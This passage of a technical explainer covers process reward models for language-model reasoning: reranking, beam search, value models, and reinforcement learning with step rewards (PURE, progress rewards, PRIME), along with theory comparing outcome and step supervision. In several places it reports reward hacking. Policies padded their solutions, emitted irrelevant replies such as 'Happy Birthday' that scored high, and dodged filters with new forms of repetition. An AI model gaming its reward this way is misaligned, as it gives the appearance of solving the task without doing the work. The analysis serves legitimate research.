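| Final answer | Scores of the solutions | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.8, 0.7 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority voting returns 7, reranking returns 2, and only weighted voting returns the correct answer, 14. A single overrated solution can make reranking fail. Majority voting doesn't use the scores, but it fails whenever the model produces one wrong answer more often than the correct one.

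In 2023, Lightman and colleagues presented evidence for reranking with a PRM. Their model, built on GPT-4, wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH test problems. The PRM picked a solution with the right answer on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions per problem, and OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) cites this as evidence that the PRM was much more reliable. The PRM also regularly picked correct solutions to problems that the model solved in only a few percent of its attempts.

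To see whether the result held on unfamiliar questions, the researchers took over 200 from recent exams and sampled 100 solutions to each.

| Exam | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics contests) | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All questions | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

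The PRM scored highest on every exam. The ORM scored below majority voting on all three AP exams and above it only on the contests, where the most common answer was rarely correct.

Models no longer need sampling and selection to score high on MATH. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, list scores of 94.8% for OpenAI's o1 and 97.3% for DeepSeek-R1 on the same 500 problems without it. The experiment is still useful as a test of which kind of reward model is better at selecting solutions.

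Lightman and colleagues admit that this comparison is flawed because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and sampled uniformly, while the researchers deliberately filled the PRM's set with convincing wrong answers. The ORM was also trained on labels from an answer check, which marks a solution as correct if it reaches the right answer, even if its reasoning is bad.

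They removed both differences in their simulation, which used the large PRM as the labeller. A small model wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and the researchers trained three series of reward models on identical solutions. One series was trained on the large PRM's step labels, one on its verdict on each whole solution, and one on the answer check. When each reward model picked from 500 solutions, the models trained on step labels did best at every training-set size. Those trained on whole-solution verdicts came second, ahead of those trained on the answer check, because the verdicts didn't reward solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

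This is good evidence that knowing where the mistake is helps a reward model learn, but it comes from mathematics, with labels from a single strong model trained on human judgements. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found little difference in final-answer accuracy between step and outcome supervision on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to scale, because in their own data a small amount of step supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

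### Searching one step at a time

Reranking pays for every solution in full, including those that go wrong on the first line. Beam search uses the PRM to drop such attempts early. The version in Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, runs as follows:

1. Sample N candidates for the first step.
2. Score each partial solution with the PRM.
3. Keep the N/M partial solutions with the highest scores and drop the others.
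4. Sample M different next steps for each survivor, which brings the number back to N.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the solutions end or the search reaches its limit of 40 rounds.
6. Choose among the finished solutions by weighted voting.

Here are two rounds on the algebra problem with N = 4 and M = 2. The fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator.

| Round | Partial solution | Score | Result |
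|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: The numerator is x and the denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.97 | Keep |
| 1 | B: The numerator is x and the denominator is 3(x − 7) | 0.08 | Drop |
| 1 | C: The numerator is 2k and the denominator is 5k | 0.92 | Keep |
| 1 | D: The fraction is 2/5, so the numerator is 2 | 0.04 | Drop |
| 2 | A, then 5x = 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 7 | 0.05 | Drop |
| 2 | A, then 5x = 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 14 | 0.96 | Keep |
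| 2 | C, then 5k = 3(2k) − 7 = 6k − 7 | 0.95 | Keep |
| 2 | C, then 5k = 3(2k − 7) = 6k − 21 | 0.07 | Drop |

The first survivor gives x = 14. The second gives k = 7, so its numerator is also 14. The faulty expansion from the earlier solution appeared again in round 2, and the search dropped it immediately. But if the PRM had wrongly scored C at 0.07 in round 1, the search would have dropped that whole approach, and later rounds could not have recovered it.

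Several variants are designed to reduce this risk. Diverse verifier tree search, one of the methods Liu and colleagues tested, splits the candidates into N/M groups that don't compete with each other. In the example, A and C would each keep their better continuation even if both of A's outscored both of C's. Lookahead search has the model write up to k further steps from each candidate, then uses the PRM's score at the end of those steps. Snell and colleagues count this as N × (k + 1) samples, so looking three steps ahead takes four times as many samples as not looking ahead.

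Monte Carlo tree search keeps a tree of partial solutions and divides the search between branches that have done well and branches it has hardly tried. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* cites REST-MCTS*, a system that uses process rewards in this kind of search and then trains the model on the solutions it finds.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to rewrite one solution from its weakest step, as Deng and colleagues did when testing their routing-based PRM. Their related method, RoCo-Rethink, finds that step directly from routing confidence and repeats the repair until the answer stops changing or it reaches the round limit. It raised three models' average scores on six benchmarks by 4.5 to 4.8 points compared with a single attempt.

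### Correct so far, or likely to succeed?

A search has to evaluate unfinished solutions, and a step can be correct without helping to reach the answer. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Given 1, 1, 4 and 6, the answer is 1 × 1 × 4 × 6. A player who starts with 1 + 1 = 2 has made no arithmetic error, but no combination of 2, 4 and 6 gives 24. A PRM trained on correctness would still give that step a high score.

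Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) show in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* that outcome labels avoid this problem. They copy the final answer's label onto every step and train a scorer to minimise the squared error. If ten training solutions share a beginning and three of them end correctly, the score v for that beginning minimises 3(1 − v)² + 7v², which gives v = 0.3. The scorer therefore learns the probability of eventual success, called a value in reinforcement learning, without separate step labels or rollouts.

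On the Game of 24, a search guided by this scorer solved 78.7% of puzzles with 20 sampled paths. Reranking 20 complete attempts solved 65.3% with an ORM and 60.3% with a PRM. When Yu and colleagues guided the search with the PRM trained on correctness, it did not steer the search towards right answers. They fixed this by relabelling its steps as good only if they were both correct and useful.

The choice of scorer hardly mattered on GSM8K's word problems, where 65.8% of final candidates had the right answer under the outcome-trained scorer and 65.9% under the PRM. The two ways of labelling steps agree 98.6% of the time on GSM8K, compared with 56.9% in the Game of 24. Labelling steps for correctness is therefore a reasonable basis for search on tasks where correct steps nearly always lead to the answer, but a poor one on puzzles with many dead ends.

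### Matching the search to the problem

Snell and colleagues studied how to spend a fixed amount of inference compute on each problem, using Google's PaLM 2 on the same 500 MATH problems. They first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, but even best-of-N could exploit it by selecting incorrect solutions that scored well. They suspected a mismatch between PaLM 2's solutions and the GPT-4 solutions in that dataset, so they trained a new PRM on PaLM 2's own rollouts.

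With few samples, beam search clearly beat best-of-N with weighted voting. As the number of samples grew towards 256, its lead shrank and it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worst with the same amount of computation. The researchers blame over-optimisation, since the search sometimes produced solutions that ended in repetitive, empty steps or consisted of only one or two steps.

The pattern depended on difficulty, which they measured by PaLM 2's own success rate and divided into five levels:

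- On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not.
- On the third and fourth levels, beam search was consistently better.
- On the hardest level, no method made much progress.

Choosing the best method for each difficulty level nearly matched ordinary best-of-N with a quarter of the samples, 16 instead of 64. That count excludes the 2,048 samples per problem that Snell and colleagues drew to estimate difficulty, so it shows what a system could save if it already knew the difficulty. They also tested a version that estimates difficulty from the PRM's scores, without an answer key. It did about as well but uses the same 2,048 samples.

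They also trained a model to revise its own answers one after another. Spending all the compute on revisions worked best for easy problems, while a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked best for harder ones. The model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so it still needed a verifier or a vote to choose among the versions. At equal total compute, the smaller model with extra inference often beat a model about 14 times larger on easy and intermediate problems, but the larger model did better on the hardest ones.

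Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with more models and found that the best method also depends on the PRM and the size of the policy. Policies with fewer than 7 billion weights did best with best-of-N on easy problems and beam search on harder ones. For policies with 72 billion weights, best-of-N worked best at every level of difficulty. Searches guided by PRMs trained on solutions from models other than the policy sometimes did worse than majority voting, because a misjudged step misdirects the whole search.

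Stronger policies gained less. With the best method for each case, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights rose from 26.0% to 66.2% on MATH-500, compared with 39.0% for majority voting. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights rose from 83.8% to 91.8%, only 4.6 points above majority voting.

Search also helped less than training on hard problems. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights scored 36.7% even with a 72-billion-weight PRM guiding its search. A model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 63.3% in a single attempt. Adding search to this model raised its score to 83.3%, a gain of six problems.

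Selection methods often fail to pick a correct solution that the model has already sampled. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that these methods still fall short of pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N samples is correct. A better scorer would find the missed solutions.

### The same comparison outside mathematics

Most of the evidence for PRMs comes from mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether it carries over to other subjects. They trained four kinds of verifier on shared base models: a discriminative ORM and PRM, which output only a number, and a generative ORM and PRM, which write out a check before giving one.

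In mathematics, each verifier was trained on PRM800K and picked from 16 solutions. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as Lightman and colleagues would have predicted. Both generative verifiers did better still, but the generative ORM slightly outperformed the generative PRM. So even in mathematics, step scores had an advantage only among verifiers that don't write out their reasoning.

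The wider test used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 subjects including law, health and history. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 labelled the steps of the training solutions, and the verifiers picked among solutions by five different models. The discriminative ORM now matched the discriminative PRM. The generative PRM did worse than the other three verifiers, and the generative ORM did best overall, without a notable drop in any subject. It also did best on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exams, both generative verifiers beat the discriminative ones, and the generative ORM matched or beat the generative PRM.

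The generative ORM performed best but took 0.057 seconds to score one solution, over a hundred times as long as either discriminative verifier (0.0005 seconds). Lee and colleagues recommend the discriminative PRM when solutions are short, step labels are clean and speed matters.

### Why step scores lose their advantage

Lee and colleagues blame noisy labels and long solutions. Few experts are available to label legal or medical reasoning step by step, so a language model does it and makes mistakes. When the researchers flipped some of PRM800K's human labels at random, the discriminative PRM's accuracy fell sharply.

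The generative PRM was robust to this noise, so its poor result probably comes from how its training data was filtered. A model writes a check of each solution, and the researchers keep the check only if its step verdicts match the labels up to the first error. If each verdict has a 95% chance of matching, the check of a five-step solution is kept 77% of the time and that of a 30-step solution only 21%. The verifier is therefore trained on few long solutions but still has to judge them in the test. An ORM's check has to match only one label, however long the solution is. In the MMLU-Pro experiments, filtering left 171,780 checks for the generative ORM and 94,156 for the generative PRM, whereas in mathematics the two numbers were nearly equal.

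Solution length also matters when the verifier is in use. Suppose a PRM accepts 98% of sound steps and rejects a solution if it rejects any step. If its errors are independent, it accepts a sound solution of n steps with probability 0.98ⁿ.

| Steps in a sound solution | Chance that the PRM passes it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 50 | 36% |

In practice, a PRM's errors are correlated. A PRM that wrongly scores one kind of step will do so each time, and solutions without that kind of step will do better than the table suggests. Reranking also compares solutions with each other, so a penalty that falls equally on all of them doesn't change the ranking. Differences in length can distort the ranking, because a careful 50-step solution has more chances to be marked down than a careless ten-step one.

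Lee and colleagues prove a more general version. Under assumptions that limit how closely neighbouring errors can be related, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while the same error for an ORM stays below a constant. But the ORM result depends on an assumption about how much the ORM's overall error varies, so it doesn't establish that long solutions are as easy to judge as short ones.

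Their measurements support the argument for the generative PRM more than for the discriminative one. Across subjects, they correlated the average number of steps with each verifier's gain over majority voting. The correlation was −0.608 for the generative PRM and −0.058 for the discriminative PRM. The two ORMs had positive correlations of 0.316 and 0.399. If each of the 14 subjects counts as one data point, only the generative PRM's correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level.

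### Solutions that correct themselves

Step labels usually end at the first error, which suits a model that never corrects its earlier steps. Suppose a model makes the familiar slip in the algebra problem, gets x = 7, then checks it and finds that 7/(21 − 7) is 1/2, not 2/5. It goes back, expands the bracket correctly and gets x = 14. A PRM may rightly give the faulty step 0.05. Under the minimum rule, the whole corrected solution then scores 0.05 and loses to a wrong solution whose worst step scores 0.30.

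Reasoning models trained with RLVR often write solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. Lee and colleagues tested PRMs and ORMs on the ProcessBench solutions of this kind, which make up 15.3% of the set, and the PRMs did particularly badly. Increasing model size from 1.5 to 7 billion weights improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, perhaps because a larger model learns the convention of stopping at the first error more thoroughly.

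An ORM might pass this test by memorising answers and ignoring the reasoning. To check this, the researchers replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions but kept the last step. The ORMs' accuracy dropped markedly, so they do use the earlier steps.

The test doesn't distinguish solutions that correct a wrong step from those that contain one and reach the right answer by luck. Lee and colleagues count both as "aha" moments, and a verifier's score rises when it approves either. That suits a user who wants the right answer, but someone who wants sound reasoning would prefer the PRM to reject the lucky solutions.

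### Can better step scorers win it back?

To check whether poor labels explained their PRM results, Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash correct the labels, and separately loosened the filter. More long solutions survived, but the training lengths still didn't match the test lengths, and the verifier's selections didn't improve. This is evidence against relabelling with a model as a fix, but it doesn't show what expert labels would do. The mathematics result, which used human labels, gives some reason to expect an improvement.

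A different training method might also help generative PRMs. Lee and colleagues used only supervised training on filtered checks, without reinforcement learning. TIPS, the verifier that learns to label steps by judging outcomes correctly, needs no such filter and so shouldn't lose its long examples. But its strong results are for finding errors, mostly in mathematics, which is a different task from picking answers in law or medicine. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) also learns step scores from outcome labels. It had the best reranking results of the PRMs compared when choosing from 32 or 64 solutions, again on MATH-500.

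Other work tries to measure how unreliable step scores are. A rollout label of 0.5 could come from one success in two attempts or from fifty in a hundred, and an ordinary PRM treats them alike. The PRM in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) outputs a reliability estimate with each score, and the search uses both to decide when to stop and which uncertain partial solution to continue. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) adds uncertainty about the policy, on the grounds that process rewards can otherwise be systematically too high. It reports more accurate scores and better selection on problems that combine text and images. Neither method removes the penalty for self-correction, which comes from what the labels measure and would remain even if the scores had no uncertainty.

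For models that reason at length, scoring the whole trace looks competitive with scoring each step. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) trains a reward model to judge the quality of reasoning traces, using only traces that reach the right answer. Using it to pick the best of 16 solutions raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2024 AIME from 44.7% to 64.0%. The reward model matched or beat two established PRMs, even though it was not trained to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

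The case for step scores is stronger with agents, which search the web or call other tools over many turns. Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2026) argue in *PRInTS* that existing PRMs fail with agents because they give yes-or-no judgments on short reasoning and can't handle an agent's growing history. Their generative PRM scores how informative a tool call is and how well the agent interprets the result, and it keeps a running summary instead of the full history. At each turn the agent proposes several next steps and takes the one with the highest score.

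This improved both open models and specialised agents on three information-seeking benchmarks, and a small agent guided this way matched or beat frontier models of the time. The method also outperformed other reward models. It avoids part of the length problem because it compares alternatives for the same turn instead of combining dozens of step scores into one score for the whole run. It can also guide an agent before it acts, which an ORM can't do because it scores only finished runs. *PRInTS* (2025) used training questions mainly in English and tested the method only for guiding agents at inference. It left using the method as a training reward to later work because of the computation required.

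## Training a model on step rewards

Searching with a PRM doesn't change the policy, so every new question needs its own search. Reinforcement learning can instead use the step scores as rewards to train the policy to generate better steps. This requires a more robust PRM, because a search can only pick from what a fixed policy generates, whereas training keeps moving the policy towards whatever scores well, including kinds of text that were not in the PRM's training data. Agrawal and colleagues regard training as the main use of PRMs and argue that researchers should judge PRMs by the policies trained with them.

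### From step scores to weight updates

PPO belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods. They sample answers from the policy, give each step a number known as its advantage, and change the weights in proportion to

```
sum over steps t of  advantage(t) × gradient of log π(step t | prompt and earlier steps)
```

A positive advantage makes a step more likely in that position, and a negative one makes it less likely.

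With an outcome reward, the advantage is usually the answer's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes four solutions to the algebra problem and only one is right. The right solution has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong one has 0 − 1/3, or about −0.33. Every step in a solution gets the same advantage, so when a solution goes wrong at step 3, training makes the two good opening steps less likely along with the mistake. Training can still correct this because the same good steps also appear in correct solutions, but it may take many samples.

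Step rewards let each step have its own advantage. The textbook rule credits a step with its return, the sum of its own reward and all later ones (often with later rewards discounted):

```
return(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(n)
```

Maximising the total step reward makes sense in a game that awards points along the way, but in reasoning it rewards padding. Twelve steps that score 0.7 each total 8.4, while five better steps that score 0.8 each total only 4.0.

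Summing step rewards can also give a high score to an argument with a fatal mistake. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step argument in which each step has a 99% chance of being right. Its expected score is 99 out of 100, but the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right.

### Crediting the weakest step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) identifies summing step scores as the main reason that training on PRM scores fails. Users of PRMs often rank finished solutions by their lowest step score, so the paper's method, PURE, makes that score the training objective. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that step's score as its return, and later steps get zero.

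The table compares the two rules on an invented four-step solution, leaving out the baseline. Wrong steps can have negative scores here.

| Step | PRM score | Return, summed | Return, PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.9 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| 2. Outlines a plan | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 3. Makes a wrong calculation | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 4. States a result | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

When the step rewards are summed, the policy learns to restate and plan more and to calculate less, even though the solution failed. Cheng and colleagues saw this in a model that learned to think about problems without solving them. PURE makes all the steps that led to the mistake less likely, much as an outcome reward would.

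PURE needs only a change to the rewards before training:

```
new reward(i) = r(i) · exp(−r(i)/T) / sum over j of exp(−r(j)/T)
```

The fraction is a weight that is larger for lower scores. With T = 0.1, the value the researchers used, step 3 gets more than 99.9% of the weight, so the ordinary sum of the new rewards is almost exactly the minimum of the old ones.

Three Qwen models were trained on about 8,000 MATH problems, with step rewards from a process reward model trained on PRM800K. One version used only step rewards, another used only an answer check, and a third used step rewards on every problem plus the answer check on a tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

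| Policy | Before training | Step rewards only | Answer check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

With summed step rewards, training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the Qwen2.5-Math-7B model's average score was around 30, well below where it started. With PURE, runs using step rewards reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 as runs using the answer check, in about 30% as many updates.

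The highest average, 53.3, depends heavily on AMC23, a small set of contest problems. The version trained with both rewards scored 82.5% on it, and the other two versions scored 60%. Without AMC23, that model averages 46.0 with both rewards, 45.4 with step rewards alone and 45.3 with the answer check alone. For the other two models, using both rewards still beats the answer check alone by more than three points when AMC23 is excluded.

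The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, which favours a method whose runs later go wrong. Every run on step rewards alone eventually went wrong. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, PRM scores kept rising after update 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write irrelevant replies such as "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. A discriminative PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, whether or not anything follows, so it gave these replies high scores.

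Another failure came from the baseline. If training subtracts an average reward for each step, solutions with more steps lose more. With a baseline of 0.1 per step, a ten-step solution loses 1.0 and a two-step solution only 0.2. The model therefore put its whole solution into one step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by setting the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum length of an answer instead of its actual length.

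An answer check doesn't prevent every failure. When the researchers doubled the step rewards in a combined run, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still passed the check, and training collapsed within five updates. Marking such solutions as wrong didn't help much, because the model switched to forms of repetition that the filter missed.

### Rewarding progress

Early results with PPO were positive but hard to interpret. In Math-Shepherd, rewarding each step raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. The baseline was the model before reinforcement learning, and an outcome reward would also have produced some of these gains. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) puts the advantage of automatically labelled PRMs over outcome reward models at only 1–2%.

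They attribute the problem to what the reward measures. A PRM trained on rollouts estimates the chance of eventual success, so using that estimate as the reward at every step rewards the policy for staying in a promising position. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.3 and is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 after the next three steps. The second step doesn't raise the estimate but still receives a reward of 0.5, and repeating it would add another 0.5.

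Setlur and colleagues reward the change in the estimate instead. The three steps then get rewards of 0.2, 0 and 0.4. Their sum, 0.6, is the last estimate minus the first, regardless of how many steps the policy takes in between. Padding adds no reward, and a step that lowers the chance of success gets a negative one.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that rewarding progress at each step is sound. A policy's expected total progress, measured by changes in any fixed policy's chance of success, equals its expected reward minus a constant, so maximising one maximises the other. They also construct a problem in which the policy that maximises the sum of success estimates scores at least a third of a point below the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the progress score is learned, the guarantee weakens as solutions get longer, because errors can build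 up over the steps.

The theorem allows any policy to be used to measure progress. Setlur and colleagues call this policy the prover, and the model learns much faster with some provers than with others. If the prover is the policy in training, the step rewards add nothing, since policy-gradient methods already credit each step with its effect on the policy's own chance of success. A very weak prover almost always fails, whatever step it continues from, and a very strong one almost always succeeds, so their success rates don't distinguish good steps from useless ones.

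Best-of-K is a convenient prover that makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, best-of-K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. For example, a step that raises q from 0.10 to 0.20 raises this probability from 1 − 0.9^K to 1 − 0.8^K.

| Prover | Chance before the step | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
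| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Best-of-4 shows a step's value most clearly, and it was also the best choice of K in the search experiments. A policy trained on estimates of strong provers' success ended up only rephrasing the question, which does not lower a strong prover's chance of success.

"Rewarding Progress" adds the prover's measure of progress to the outcome reward during training. The paper tests this on Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion weights, after tuning them on MATH. Accuracy rose by 11% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger. Both gains were more than 7% larger than those from the outcome reward alone. Training was also about six times as sample-efficient, not counting the rollouts needed to train the progress scorer.

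The 2-billion-weight model was the best prover for both policies, including the larger one, so the policies were probably not just copying a stronger teacher.

The 2-billion-parameter policy trained on progress rewards also wrote more varied solutions. Given 64 or more attempts per problem, it solved more problems than either the model before reinforcement learning or the policy trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-trained policy solved fewer than the original model, perhaps because its attempts had become too similar. An outcome reward makes every step of a failed solution less likely, while a progress reward can still encourage the useful steps.

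### Learning step rewards during training

A fixed PRM becomes less reliable as the policy's solutions move away from those the PRM was trained on. Updating an ordinary PRM during training would require new step labels for each batch. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the implicit PRM described earlier, which learns from outcomes. Its method, PRIME, gives each token that model's log-ratio reward, β · log(π_reward / π_ref), where π_reward is the language model that serves as the reward model and β is 0.05.

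Each round of PRIME has five stages:

1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem.
2. A program checks the answers, and the method drops problems that are too easy or too hard.
3. The reward model trains on the results, so that the total reward of correct solutions rises and that of incorrect ones falls.
4. The updated reward model scores every token.
5. The policy trains on these scores together with the outcome reward.

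The policy, the reward model and the reference model all start as the same model, so at first the ratio is 1 for every token and all token rewards are zero. Training therefore begins with outcome rewards alone.

Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with outcome rewards on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. The starting model averaged 28.8%. After 240 updates, the model trained with outcome rewards averaged 36.9% and the one trained with PRIME averaged 41.0%. PRIME needed only 40% as many updates to reach the same training reward. Each update took 680 seconds with PRIME and 531 with outcome rewards, so PRIME was about twice as fast in elapsed time.

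Updating the reward model online mattered more than training it in advance. A reward model trained beforehand on 500,000 extra examples was more accurate at first, but when the researchers kept it fixed, its accuracy fell as the policy changed. The reward model that started without this training but was updated online became more accurate and produced the better policy.

PRIME clearly beat outcome rewards within its own set-up, but the size of its advantage depends on the outcome-only run it is compared with. When Cheng and colleagues tested the final PRIME model, it averaged 48.9 on their five benchmarks. Their own outcome-only model, trained from the same Qwen base model with a different recipe, averaged 48.3.

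PRIME's success also shows that a reward model can provide a useful training signal without being good at detecting errors. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, the implicit PRM was poor at finding the first wrong step. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of reward model, reports that adding data with step labels did not improve the model's ranking of finished solutions. The token rewards may help by spreading the outcome signal over the solution, without locating mistakes precisely.

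### Why DeepSeek did without a PRM

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, is the best-known case against step rewards. DeepSeek counted PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons:

- It is hard to define what a step is in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right. Models make unreliable labellers, and human labelling doesn't scale.
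- A learned reward model invites reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

The third reason applies equally to learned outcome rewards, and DeepSeek avoided both kinds of learned reward for reasoning tasks. It trained R1-Zero, an early version of the model, only on whether its answers were correct and in the required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Another reason DeepSeek did not reward individual steps is that it suspected human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover.

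DeepSeek used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, where no program can check the answer. It added these preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final training stage, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

PRIME addresses some of these objections. It scores tokens, so nobody has to define a step or label one, and its reward model learns from solutions that training already produces. But it still requires a way to check answers, and its experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model, so they don't show that the method would work in a run of DeepSeek's size. Cui and colleagues, who developed PRIME, wrote in 2025 that the industry's leading models relied mainly on verifiable outcome rewards and had yet to show meaningful progress with denser ones.

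### Whether outcomes carry enough information

DeepSeek's result shows that outcome rewards can be enough. Jia and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. They consider a fixed set of solutions, each with only a total reward, and fit a function that divides each total among the steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in estimating how good a new policy is stays below a constant times

```
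H^(3/2) · √( C · log(N/δ) / D )
```

H is the number of steps, D is the number of solutions in the data, and N is the number of reward functions under consideration, one of which must be the true one. If C stays fixed, the data needed for a given error grows only roughly as the cube of H, so doubling H takes about eight times as much data. In this sense, learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors.

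Much depends on C, which measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and possible next steps, of how often the new policy reaches that situation and takes that step to how often the data does. C can stay small when many routes lead to the same situation, as in chess. The same ratio for whole solutions grows much faster. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each of 20 particular steps, it is about a million times as likely to write that exact sequence.

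For a language model, the situation is all the text so far, so two solutions that diverge never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of token-level DPO, where the step ratio essentially becomes the whole-solution ratio. The theorem still holds, but C can then grow exponentially with the solution's length, so the bound may guarantee very little for long solutions.

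The theorem also covers only data collected in advance, not online learning, in which the policy gathers its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the online case and proves that some problems have an exponential gap between outcome feedback and step feedback.

Emadi reaches a similarly pessimistic result for long chains by asking how much an outcome reveals about one early step. Later steps blur the evidence, since a good start can end badly and a later step can repair a bad one. Let Δ² measure how different the situations after a good and a bad step are, and let η be the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step. To tell the two apart from outcomes alone, with a total error rate of at most ε, a learner needs at least

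```
(1 − ε)² / ( η^(steps remaining) · Δ² )
```

outcomes, provided that the signal left at the end is weak.

Suppose a solution is either on track or off track, and each step has a 5% chance of switching it to the other. Then η is (1 − 2 × 0.05)², or 0.81. After 20 more steps, only about 1.5% of the signal remains, so the minimum number of outcomes is nearly 70 times what it would be without the decay.

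Rearranging the formula gives a critical horizon, the greatest distance from the end at which a learner could still judge a step. With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, this horizon depends strongly on η.

| η | Critical horizon, in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 109 |
| 0.99 | 1,146 |

Doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven steps when η is 0.9. Sampling many continuations from the same point helps less than it seems to, because their results are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, any number of continuations is equivalent to at most ten independent ones. When the number of steps exceeds the horizon, Emadi recommends checking some intermediate steps. Evenly spaced checks are best if every step loses signal at the same rate.

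The two theorems are compatible. Jia and colleagues assume good coverage and ask whether a learner can tell which policies are better overall. Emadi asks whether a learner can judge a particular early step, and notes that Jia and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to long chains because the coverage ratio grows exponentially there.

Emadi's bound, too, makes a restrictive assumption, that outcomes are the only evidence about whether a step is right. A model that learned to expand brackets in pretraining doesn't need thousands of wrong answers to detect the error in 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 7. How much the bound matters in practice also depends on η. If an early mistake nearly always ruins the solution, η is close to 1 and outcomes remain informative over a very long chain. Emadi tested the predictions on artificial chains and on GSM8K, whose problems are short.

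Another problem arises when the policy almost never succeeds. If none of the solutions sampled for a question is correct, all the rewards are equal and the model has nothing to learn from. DeepSeek sampled 16 solutions per question. If the model solves a problem 15% of the time, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 16 is correct. But if a problem takes 50 steps and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, it solves the problem only 0.5% of the time, and the chance of at least one correct solution falls to 8%.

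*h1* (2025) shows in a simplified model that the training signal from rewarding only the final answer shrinks exponentially with the length of the task. In the same model, training on short problems first and gradually lengthening them is as efficient as giving a reward at every step. A developer who can arrange problems by length may therefore get much of the benefit of step rewards without a process reward model.

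### When the step score is the only reward

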